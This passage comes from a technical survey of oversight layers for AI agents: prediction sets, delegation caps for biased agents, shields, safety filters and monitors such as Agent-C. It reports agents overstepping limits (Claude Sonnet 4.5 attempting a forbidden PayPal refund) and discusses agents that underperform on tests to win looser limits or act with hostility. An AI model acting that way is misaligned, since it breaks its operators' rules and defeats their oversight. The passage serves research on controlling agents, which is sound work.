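All these effects were statistically significant. The conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer, so part of the benefit came from effectively giving people a single recommendation. Object recognition was the only task on which people with conformal sets did better than the model alone. On emotion recognition, they scored 59.1%, compared with the model's 67.2%.

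*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) directly compares prediction sets with single recommendations. Participants saw either the model's most probable label for an image or a conformal set. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants shown sets found the predictions more useful and trusted the model more. Cresswell and colleagues criticise the study for using hand-picked images, including some on which the model's first choice was wrong but the set contained the right answer. This selection should have favoured the sets, which makes the lack of a clear gain in accuracy more notable.

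### Which options to remove

A good shortlist depends on the chooser's weaknesses as well as on the model's ranking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the best set leaves out the most probable label. The three labels have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the expert never confuses the second with the third but often confuses both with the first. When choosing from all three, the expert is right 49% of the time. Removing the first label raises accuracy to 60%, because the expert is then always right when the second or third is correct.

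In a similar example, accuracy falls from 40% to 34% when the set grows from one label to two, then rises to 44% with all three. A designer therefore can't assume that widening the set always moves performance in the same direction. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and so is finding one guaranteed to come close. They offer a fast method that adds labels one at a time, using data on which labels the expert confuses.

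Removing options also harms some people who would have chosen correctly without help. In the example, average accuracy improves, but the expert can no longer be right when the first label is correct. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) design systems that keep the frequency of such harm below a chosen limit. Their experiments show a trade-off between this limit and average accuracy.

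### Narrowing a sequence of decisions

The studies of shortlists for labels used separate questions, but an agent's choices affect its later options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested narrowed sets in a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

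An AI system trained on 150,000 simulated games gives each burning tile a score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The player may choose only tiles whose score is within a width w of the highest. At w = 1 the player may choose any burning tile, and at w = 0 the set usually contains only the highest-scoring tile. A small random bonus for the other tiles makes the average result change smoothly with w. A search algorithm can therefore test a few widths and rule out ranges around the poor ones.

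In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games, with 400 games at each width. At the best width, the average reward was 29.65% higher than when people chose freely and 2.31% higher than when the AI played alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so this means about 30% and 2% fewer lost tiles. Both differences were statistically significant for widths between 0.08 and 0.12.

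The smaller gain, over the AI alone, may be overstated because picking the best of 40 widths tends to exaggerate its advantage. It is still the relevant gain for choosing between a set and a prescription, since the AI alone shows what would happen if players had to follow a single prescribed action. The experiment did not test a single recommendation that players could ignore. The much larger gain over free choice mostly reflects how much better the AI was than the players.

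The AI scores each move as if the player will play well afterwards, so the sets have the same weakness as the set that permits the template for every ticket. A player who always picked the worst permitted tile could lose far more than one would expect from w. Straitouri and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how real players perform at each width. This gives a good average for those players but no guarantee for others.

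### When the chooser is a language model

The worst-case calculations apply to language models as well as people, because they make no assumption about how the chooser decides. A developer could also tune the width for a language model by experiment, and this would be cheaper than doing so with people. The wildfire study cost £5,280, whereas a developer can run a language-model agent through thousands of simulated tasks without paying participants. But the best width may differ between models, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each change of model.

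The measured gains from the human studies are less likely to carry over to AI agents. People did better with shortlists partly because the AI that narrowed their options was more accurate than they were. A capable agent is more accurate than a simple oversight layer, so narrowing its options is more likely to remove its best action. Cresswell and colleagues saw signs of this in object recognition, where people with the model's shortlists did worse than people without help on several kinds of object that the model recognised poorly.

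The gain also depends on whether the chooser has information that the narrowing system lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses when a person assisted by an AI does better than either alone. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI capability in which this can happen. By analogy, a language model that chooses from a set narrowed by a similar model may add little unless it has information the other model lacks, such as the user's messages or the results of its tool calls.

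AI agents' errors may also be more uniform than people's. The averages in the human studies cover hundreds or thousands of people, whose mistakes partly cancel out. If a company uses the same model for every task, a tendency to pick one poor permitted action can recur in every session, as with the agent that always uses the template. The worst case is then a more realistic guide than it is for a varied group of people, even if the agent shares the company's aims.

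There is some evidence that language models, like the participants who could overrule the shortlist, misjudge when to rely on help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) compares letting an agent decide when to seek help with leaving that decision to an external rule. The rule estimates how likely help is to improve the agent's answer and calls for it when the estimate exceeds a threshold. It also occasionally calls for help at random to check its estimates. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the rule called for help much less often than the agent did in all four applications, which included medical diagnosis and mathematics. It missed useful help about as rarely as the agent did, or more rarely.

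This experiment varied access to help, not the set of permitted actions, so it supports strict sets only indirectly. A developer could test strict sets directly by giving the same agent the same shortlist twice, once as a limit and once as advice. The developer could then compare both results with those of an agent that must take the top-ranked action.

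## How wide the set should be when the agent's aims differ

A skilled agent may still choose badly for a company if its aims differ slightly from the company's. Suppose an agent rents servers for a company's computing jobs. The right budget for a job is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000, and only the agent can determine it. But the agent's developer trained it to avoid slow jobs, so it always prefers a budget $200 above the right one. A permitted set can limit the overspending, but it also leaves the agent less able to fit the budget to the job.

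Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal, here the company, knows less than the agent and cannot pay it for good results, so the company can only restrict the agent's options. The company looks for the set with the best expected result, given that the agent will pick the option it likes best. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) contrasts this criterion with the guaranteed result, which is closer to the worst-case values of the previous sections.

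Bengt Holmström founded this line of work in the late 1970s and continued it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found the best rule for a uniform distribution and particular preferences. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set more generally and showed that it is an interval if the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's.

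### The standard case

Let θ be the right action, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The company's loss from an action a is (a − θ)². The agent's loss is (a − θ − b)², which is smallest when a is b above θ. For the server agent, one unit is $1,000 and b is 0.2.

Suppose the company permits every action up to a cap c, which is at least b. If θ is below c − b, the agent takes its favourite action θ + b, and the company loses b². If θ is higher, the agent takes c, and the company loses (c − θ)². The expected loss is

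L(c) = (c − b) · b² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which simplifies to

L(c) = c · b² + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3.

The derivative, b² − (1 − c)², is zero at c = 1 − b. At this cap the expected loss is

L(1 − b) = b² − (4/3) · b³.

The formula holds for b up to 1/2, because beyond that 1 − b would be lower than b.

The server agent's best cap is therefore $800. It affects every job whose right budget is above $600, and the right budgets of these jobs average $800. A fifth of all jobs need more than $800, so the cap sometimes forbids the right budget. Raising it would help with those jobs but would also let the agent overspend more on others.

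If the company prescribes one action instead, the best choice is 0.5, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no limit | Loss with one prescribed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
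| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, most of the benefit comes from letting the agent choose, and the cap adds little. Above a bias of about 0.29, giving the agent no limits is worse than prescribing the action, but giving it the right cap is still better. At b = 1/2 the advantage disappears, because the agent wants at least 0.5 for every job. Under a cap of 0.5 it always picks 0.5, which is the same result as prescribing 0.5.

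A set beats a single action only when the bias is small enough relative to the range of right actions. If the right action is uniformly distributed over a range of width w, the bias b must be less than w/2. The server agent should therefore have a choice on jobs whose right budgets vary by more than $400. When they vary less, the company does just as well with a fixed budget.

### When gaps or a single action are better

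A company could also permit low and high budgets but forbid some in between. If the agent's favourite budget is in the lower half of this gap, the agent chooses the lower edge instead, which usually helps the company. If its favourite is in the upper half, it chooses the upper edge, which hurts the company. With a uniform distribution, both happen equally often, so the shifts cancel on average. But the choices fit the jobs less closely, so the gap leaves the company slightly worse off.

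The balance changes if lower values of θ are more common. Let f be the probability density of θ and f′ its slope. Removing a narrow gap of width g changes the expected loss by about

(g³/12) · (f(θ) + b · f′(θ)),

where θ is the state in which the agent's favourite is the middle of the gap. The gap helps if the expression is negative, meaning that the density falls steeply enough for the given bias. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, prove that a cap is best if f + b · f′ is positive everywhere and that a single action is best if it is negative everywhere. For any distribution with a smooth density, they find that a cap is best if the bias is small enough.

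Suppose most computing jobs are small, with a density f proportional to e^(−5θ). Then f′ = −5f, and a single action is best for any bias above 0.2. An agent with a bias of 0.3 should get a fixed budget of about $190, which is the average of the right budgets. If the right budgets were uniformly distributed, the same agent should get a cap of $700.

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which a gap between permitted actions removes the conflict. Adapted to the server agent, the example has a right budget of either $400 or $900, with equal probability, and an agent that wants $100 more. If the company permits only these two budgets, the agent picks the right one every time. When a small job calls for $400, the agent would like $500, but $400 is closer to that than $900 is. The best cap, $900, would let it spend $500 on small jobs, for an expected loss of 0.005. In general, an agent that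 wants b more than the right amount prefers the right action to the next higher option if the two are at least 2b apart.

Gaps in the permitted set can also help if the agent's wishes vary too little with the situation. A security agent might prefer a moderate response to every alert, while the company wants it to ignore false alarms and shut down the server in a real attack. Without the moderate option, the agent has to choose between ignoring the alert and shutting down the server. Melumad and Shibano found that with enough disagreement, the best rule makes the agent's action jump at some point. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier models in which removing the middle options gives the agent a stronger reason to gather information before it decides.

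He and colleagues study a company that doesn't know how often each situation arises and wants to limit its expected loss in the worst one. If the company uses a fixed set, it should permit every action from 0 to 1 when b is at most 1/2, and only the action 0.5 otherwise. But it can do better by drawing the set at random and showing it to the agent. For b = 1/2, the best random rule always permits 0.41, never permits anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and sometimes permits a range of higher actions. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.17, because the gap keeps the agent at 0.41 when little is needed and the random range sometimes lets it go higher when the situation requires it.

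### An unknown bias

A company is unlikely to know an AI agent's bias exactly. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, criticise classic delegation models for assuming that it does. If the company can at least assign probabilities to biases between 0 and 1/2, it can average the derivative of the loss over them. As Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show, the best cap is then

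c = 1 − √E[b²].

If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the best cap is 0.72, compared with 0.80 for a known bias of 0.2. Uncertainty lowers the cap because the cap depends on E[b²], which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. Training that reduces the average bias and research that reduces the uncertainty both allow a looser cap. This assumes that the agent never wants too little; if it might, the company also needs a floor.

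Companies often test an agent before they decide what to permit, and Bergemann and colleagues ask when such tests help. In their model, agents can understate their capability but not overstate it. If more capable agents are less biased, the company can set looser caps for higher scores. No agent then gains by hiding its ability, and the company does as well as if it knew the bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the company would like to give them tighter caps, but they could score badly on purpose to get looser ones. Its best option is then to set the same cap for every agent, so the test doesn't help.

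An agent might also be hostile. Suppose that with 90% probability it shares the company's aims exactly, and otherwise it always picks the most harmful permitted action. The best interval centred on 0.5 then runs from 0.24 to 0.76. It shrinks as hostility becomes more likely, and permitting only a single action is best once the probability of hostility reaches one half.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) limits how many decisions a possibly hostile AI can influence. The AI predicts which patients need a treatment, and the designer chooses which patient attributes it sees. If 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. Letting the AI influence more patients' treatment improves the best possible outcome but makes the worst one worse.

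### More than one decision

The standard case has only one decision, but agents make many. An agent that can place several orders for the same job can get around an $800 cap on each order by splitting a $1,000 purchase in two. The cap therefore has to apply to the job's total.

When the agent makes many decisions, however, the company can limit their total instead of capping each one, which may work much better. Suppose the agent sets the budgets for 100 independent jobs at once and may spend at most $50,000 in total. It still wants an extra $200 for every job, but the limit doesn't allow that, so it lowers all its preferred budgets by the same amount until they fit. Each budget is then off by the difference between $500 and the average right budget for these 100 jobs. The expected loss per job is about 1/(12 × 100), or 0.0008, compared with 0.029 for a separate cap on each job. The method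 relies on the bias being the same for every job. An agent that wants to overspend on only one kind of job would take the money from the others.

Repeated decisions also tempt the company to overrule the agent. In *Relational Delegation*, the agent recommends a project and the principal makes the final decision. If the principal can't credibly promise to accept recommendations it dislikes, the agent stops revealing exactly what it knows, and the best arrangement is a short menu of fixed projects. Software that enforces a published set makes it easier for the company to keep that promise.

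### Catastrophic actions

With squared losses and a known bias b, even an agent without limits never misses the right action by more than b. But real tools also offer actions such as deleting a customer database, where the harm has little to do with the distance from the right action. In the standard case, the loss from a prescription is 0.083, so discretion can gain at most that much. If the set includes an action with a loss of 1,000, a 1 in 12,000 chance that the agent takes it cancels that gain.

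The company should therefore first remove forbidden actions and those that can lead to them, as in the procedure for computing the largest safe set, and then decide how wide a set to permit from the actions that remain. If safety rules out every action above some level h, the best cap is the lower of h and 1 − b.

### An agent that knows less than expected

Discretion helps only if the agent uses good information. If the server agent has no information about a job, it expects the right budget to be $500 and spends $700, which the $800 cap allows. The expected loss is 0.083 + 0.040 = 0.123, well above the loss from a prescription.

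A cap of $500 is safer. An uninformed agent then spends $500, as it would if that amount were prescribed. An agent spends less than the cap only when its estimate of the right budget plus $200 is under $500. It then spends that sum, which is closer to its estimate than $500 is. So if the agent draws correct conclusions from what it knows, this cap never has a higher expected loss than prescribing $500. With a fully informed agent, the loss is 0.056.

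Jia examines a principal that wants the best guarantee regardless of how much the agent knows. The principal can get it by prescribing the average right action or by capping the agent's choice at that action. The two rules do equally well by this standard, but prescribing a single action is simpler.

The agent's information may also be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may rely on sources the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a vendor's web page. A page that exaggerates how much computing power a job needs has the same effect as an upward bias, and a cap limits the damage. But a cap doesn't help if a source leads the agent to spend too little.

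### Delegation models for AI systems

Little research has applied delegation theory to AI so far, and most of it is theoretical. Fudenberg and Liang noted in 2025 that economic theorists had only recently begun to study misaligned AI. Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary and its standard case oversimplified. To use the formula for the best cap, a company would have to estimate its agent's bias, for example by comparing past budgets with what the jobs actually required.

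It is also unclear how well a steady bias describes today's agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but that this may change as agents act for different users and organisations. An agent's instructions can also create a bias. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an agent closes support tickets unresolved because it was told to resolve them quickly.

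Herrmann and colleagues use a more general model and reach a conclusion similar to the w/2 rule. Handing an agent every possible decision is rational only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with the principal's. But for a particular kind of decision, an agent with quite different values can be worth using if it is much better informed or has better options.

The assumption that the principal can't pay the agent also doesn't fit every case. A developer can easily reward an AI during training, whereas a company that rents a finished model can usually only restrict it. Bergemann and colleagues study a weaker AI monitoring a stronger one when both may be biased. They construct a menu of reward schedules from which the monitor chooses, and prove that the stronger AI then takes the action that people want, even if the designer knows neither bias.

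## Enforcing the set: masking, refusing or replacing actions

A permitted set limits an agent only if software enforces it. Suppose an online shop allows its customer-service agent to send a refund to the original card or a gift card, or to pass the case to a person. A customer wants the refund sent to a PayPal account, and the agent is inclined to agree. The oversight layer can remove the PayPal option before the agent chooses, refuse the agent's call, or replace the call with a permitted one.

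| Method | Input | Operation | Output | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | the state | The layer computes the permitted set and hides every other option. | the agent's choice from the set | The layer has to know the set before the agent chooses. |
| Refusing | the state and the agent's proposal | The layer checks whether the proposal is in the set. | the proposed action, or an error message | Doing nothing may be unsafe, and the agent may not find a permitted action. |
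| Replacing | the state and the agent's proposal | The layer substitutes a permitted action for a forbidden one. | always a permitted action | The substitute may not serve the task. |

A mask can rescale the agent's probabilities, like the pre-shields in the first section. If the agent has a 60% probability of choosing PayPal, 30% for the card and 10% for the gift card, the mask removes PayPal and raises the card to 75% and the gift card to 25%. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) adds a default policy for states in which no action passes, and warns that an inaccurate mask can discard the best action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the layer has time to verify only a few actions, a learning agent cannot explore enough to find the best one.

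Refusal is less demanding, because the layer judges only the action that the agent proposes. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much refusal adds to telling the agent the state of its task. Their agents worked through simulated projects in which some steps were finished, blocked or cancelled. Using only the conversation, a large Qwen3 model completed 38% of projects without a mistake. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction at every turn raised it to 84%. When software also refused any step that the project's state ruled out, the figure was 98%. In one project, the agent repeated a finished step although the checklist marked it as done.

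The advantage of refusal over instructions was no longer significant when the model reasoned before each turn. Refusal can also do harm if the layer misclassifies the situation. In one benchmark, the layer had to detect from free text when a task was due, and enforcing its output made a smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone. Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

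### Shields that offer a set and shields that correct

Research on shields began with replacement. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a shield to protect hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. The shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when that output would break one of a few critical rules.

One example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. If the farm road has green and the controller requests green for both, the shield could keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. Turning both red is the better correction because either road can have green next.

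After a mistake, the shield also has to infer which permitted output the controller was meant to produce, since this affects which later outputs count as new mistakes. In Bloem and colleagues' design, the shield tracks every possible answer and drops those that later outputs rule out. It may deviate from the controller for at most k steps after a mistake. If a second mistake occurs during this period, the shield still enforces the rules but may no longer keep its changes small. For the traffic light, their tool found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

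Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Their preemptive and post-posed shields are the pre-shield and post-shield of the first section. Both compute the same set of states from which the agent can stay safe. The preemptive shield then returns a list of every action certain to lead to one of them. The post-posed shield passes the agent's action if it is on that list, and otherwise replaces it with an "arbitrary but fixed" action from the list.

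In the main example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

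Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the arcade game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. On the tank, shielded agents also found the best policy sooner. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. All these shields needed a model of the environment, which the researchers call the method's main drawback.

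Krasowski and colleagues later compared masking, replacement and projection, which replaces an action with the closest safe one, on simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Their mask for continuous actions may have been at a disadvantage because it had to approximate the safe set with a box centred on the full range of actions, which can exclude many safe actions.

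*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared shields that restrict the agent during training with shields that correct it only after training. Agents that trained with a shield learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits. Agents that were given a shield only later had sometimes learned an unsafe strategy that conflicted with it, so each correction could hurt their performance more. This matters for language-model agents because companies usually add an oversight layer to a finished model.

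Correcting as little as possible also has a drawback. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may cause the system to oscillate at the edge of the safe region, with the agent repeatedly approaching the edge and the shield turning it back.

### Safety filters

Control engineers use safety filters to correct actions that vary continuously, such as speed or steering angle. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, and its speed in metres per second may not exceed half its distance from the wall in metres. At a distance of 4 metres, the limit is 2 m/s. The filter passes a command of 1 m/s from the robot's controller unchanged, but reduces a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s.

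Let h be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. Since h shrinks at the rate v, the limit v ≤ 0.5 · h means that

dh/dt ≥ −0.5 · h.

A robot that always drives at the limit is 4 · e^(−0.5t) metres from the wall after t seconds. It is about 1.5 metres away after two seconds and keeps getting closer without ever touching the wall. A function such as h, whose rate of change the filter limits in this way, is called a control barrier function. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable function is hard to find in general, especially when obstacles move.

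The filter chooses the permitted speed closest to the requested one, so it is an example of projection:

minimise |v − v_requested| subject to v ≤ 0.5 · h.

The guarantee assumes that the filter adjusts the speed continuously. If it acts only once every three seconds, a robot that starts 4 metres away at 2 m/s hits the wall before the next correction. With this limit, the filter has to act more often than once every two seconds.

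Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions. If an agent proposes an $80 refund and the limit is $50, the nearest permitted amount is $50. But if it proposes a refund to a PayPal account and the only permitted options are a card or a gift card, there is no obvious way to measure which is closer.

### Checking tool calls as the model writes them

A language model writes a tool call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the layer can intervene before the call is complete. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that does this. Developers write rules about the order of tool calls and about stored data. One rule allows the agent to retrieve an order only if it has already identified the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer.

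For each tool call, Agent-C takes the following steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C adds the finished call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that tests whether a formula can be true, determines whether the extended record can still comply with the rules.
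4. If it can, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model writes another.
5. If the permitted number of attempts runs out, Agent-C issues a harmless error call, which tells the model what may have gone wrong.

This method combines features of masking and refusal. The layer never lists the permitted calls, but the model replaces a forbidden call before anything happens outside the model. Commercial providers do not share the token probabilities that step 4 needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole reply and prompts the model again. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that supported both methods, deleting only the faulty part raised the share of retail tasks completed from 37% to 42% and cut generated tokens by up to 54%.

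Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer. They added 17 tasks of each kind in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which enforces written rules, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge. The table shows the retail results. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, and harm is the share of the added tasks in which the customer's forbidden plan succeeded.

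| Agent | Oversight | Followed the rules | Completed the task | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
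| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

In one of these tasks, the PayPal refund, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without oversight tried to make the payment even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it declined and passed the case to a person. Better compliance accounts for part of the rise in completed tasks, since a task with a violation counts as a failure. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, however, agents completed more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Agent-C also made ordinary tasks take 44% longer on average than without oversight.

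Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. This guarantee extends to the company's policy only if the formal rules match it. The check is also weaker than the backward computation of the largest safe set, because the solver tests only whether some continuation would comply, not whether the agent can keep complying whatever the environment does. Agent-C could therefore let the release agent start a rollout that goes live on its own.

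### Recovery instead of refusal

Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed. Their safety filter for language-model agents combines a monitor that checks each proposed action with a fallback policy that acts when the monitor rejects one.

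Let ℓ(s) measure how far state s is from failure, with negative values for states that count as failures. For a shopping agent, ℓ could be the budget minus the total in the cart. Leaving chance aside, the value of the current state is

V = max over policies of the minimum of ℓ(sₜ) over all future times t.

The filter is based on how close the agent would come to failure if it did everything it could to avoid it. The filter passes an action if failure remains avoidable afterwards, and otherwise hands control to the fallback policy. Pandya and colleagues trained the filter and the fallback policy together by fine-tuning a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model in simulators that report outcomes such as collisions.

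In the driving experiment, the agent read a text description of a road with two obstacles and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car moved at a constant speed. When the fallback policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller with direct access to the simulator's state and 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The researchers then used the filter to protect several Llama models driving in a simulation. The models arrived safely more often with the filter than with any of the alternatives designed for realistic use. A monitor that could only stop the run had the fewest crashes, but Pandya and colleagues describe this as cheating, because the simulation ended when the monitor intervened, whereas a real car would keep moving. The models also arrived safely no more often with this monitor than without protection.

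Adding a good fallback policy to the stop-only monitor hardly helped. The monitor had learned to detect crashes only one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away. A layer that replaces actions therefore has to intervene early enough for the replacement to work.

The learned filter offers no formal guarantee. It recognised as unsafe only 56% of the proposals after which its own fallback policy would have failed. In the shopping experiment, it had to keep a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. The filter and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model without the additional training succeeded with five.

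### What each method can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce nothing but safety properties. A requirement is a safety property if every violation becomes certain at some step of the run. When a run violates the requirement, the monitor has to halt it at some step, and it would halt every other run with the same beginning. If the monitor never halts an acceptable run, no acceptable run can share that beginning, so the violation was already certain at that step.

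Even some safety properties are unenforceable, because the monitor cannot see or block certain events or because stopping the system would itself cause harm. For example, halting the water tank's controller while the valve is open would let the tank overflow.

Unlike halting, refusing an action lets the agent continue. But a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot force one, as Zhang and colleagues note. Agent-C's rules, for example, can require the agent to close every file it opens, but if the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. The proof that a whole session complies with the rules covers only sessions that end without this error.

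A mask can force an action if the agent must choose something and the mask leaves only one option. When the reading agent reaches its deadline of 100 files, a mask that leaves only "answer" makes it answer, whereas refusing the next read does not.

Jay Ligatti and colleagues (2005) studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress actions and insert new ones. For example, a company may require that every withdrawal from one account has a matching deposit in another by the end of the session. This requirement is not a safety property, because the deposit may still come after the withdrawal. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either allow the withdrawal, and risk that the agent never makes the deposit, or block legitimate transfers. An edit automaton can hold back the withdrawal until the agent requests the deposit, and then carry out both. If the agent never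 requests the deposit, the automaton never carries out the withdrawal.

Holding actions back works only if the agent can continue without their real results. Many agents wait for the result of one tool call before they make the next, so the layer would have to return a provisional result. Bloem and colleagues rule out delays because a hardware shield must respond immediately. Their shields can only replace one output with another in the same step, which is enough for safety properties where inaction would be dangerous.

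### When the layer makes the decision

If the layer chooses the replacement, it makes the decision that the set was meant to leave to the better-informed agent. In the refund example, a layer that automatically refunds the card might send money to a closed account, even though the customer has just told the agent that the account is closed.

How much this matters depends on the alternatives. The water tank's valve can only be open or closed, so when one position is forbidden, the layer has no choice to make. Projection can also be harmless if its measure of distance matches the agent's preferences. The server agent in the previous section always prefers the permitted budget closest to its favourite. If it requests $900 under a cap of $800, the filter changes the request to $800, which the agent would have chosen from the permitted set anyway.

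Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The layer carries out the first permitted action on the list and chooses one itself only if none is permitted. In their larger grid world, the only agent that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. A customer-service agent could likewise list the gift card as its second choice after PayPal.

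The agent also needs to know about the replacement, or it may tell the customer that the money is on its way to PayPal. During training, replacement can make an agent depend on the layer. If an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, the agent has no reason to stop making such proposals, so the layer has to remain in place after training. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, penalizing the agent for each intervention improved training.

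The more often a layer intervenes, the more it acts as a controller. In another experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the filter gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver. Safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%, but the filter intervened in 62% of steps. A fallback policy used that often has to be tested as thoroughly as the agent, for performance as well as safety.

Refusal can also shift the decision to the layer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program that attempts every requested step would score 100% behind their gate if the gate's record of the project were exact, because the gate would make every difficult decision. In most tasks, however, several permitted actions remain after a refusal, and the agent can use what it knows to choose among them. Replacement is easier to justify when there is no time for another proposal, as with a car approaching an obstacle. A shop usually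 has time to return an error and wait for the agent's next call.

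## Why the widest safe set can hinder an agent that tries again

In supervisory control theory, an event that the supervisor blocks does not happen. But when an oversight layer refuses a language-model agent's tool call, the agent receives an error and can propose the same action again or a different one. Each proposal requires another model call, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu account for this time and expense in the theory and prove that an agent can need many more calls under the largest safe set than under a stricter safe set.

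### The replanning loop

Gu and Zhu model the agent's task as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions move marks between places. A mark can represent an approval, a unit of budget or the fact that releases are open. The state is the arrangement of all the marks, and an action is possible only if the marks it needs are present. When the agent proposes a tool call, the layer matches the call to an action in the net and checks the call's arguments. It then checks that the action is possible in the current state and that the permitted-set rule allows it.

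If the call fails any of these checks, the layer returns an error, the state stays the same and the agent proposes again. Gu and Zhu call this the replanning closed loop. A refused proposal carries a penalty of 1, and an accepted one carries a penalty of c, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. Events that the layer cannot block, such as incidents, carry no penalty. The run ends when the task reaches a finished state, and the designer can add a final penalty for poor outcomes, such as the agent abandoning the task.

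The intrusiveness of a rule is the expected total cost of a run. This is the expected number of refusals when c = 0 and the expected number of model calls when c = 1. A safe nonblocking rule is least intrusive if no other such rule has a lower expected total cost.

The calculation assumes that the agent never sees the permitted set and that, after a refusal, it draws its next proposal from the same probabilities as before. The safety guarantee does not depend on either assumption.

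### A safe room that wastes calls

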